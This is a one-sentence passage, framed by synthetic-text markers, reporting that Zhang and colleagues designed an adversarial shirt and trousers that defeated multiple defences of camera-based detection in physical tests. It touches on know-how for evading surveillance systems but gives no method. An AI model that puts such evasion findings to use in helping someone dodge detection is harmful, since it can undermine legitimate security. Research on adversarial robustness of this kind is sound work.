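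Zhang and colleagues designed an adversarial shirt and trousers that defeated multiple defences in physical tests, so an attacker may not need to know which defence a camera uses.
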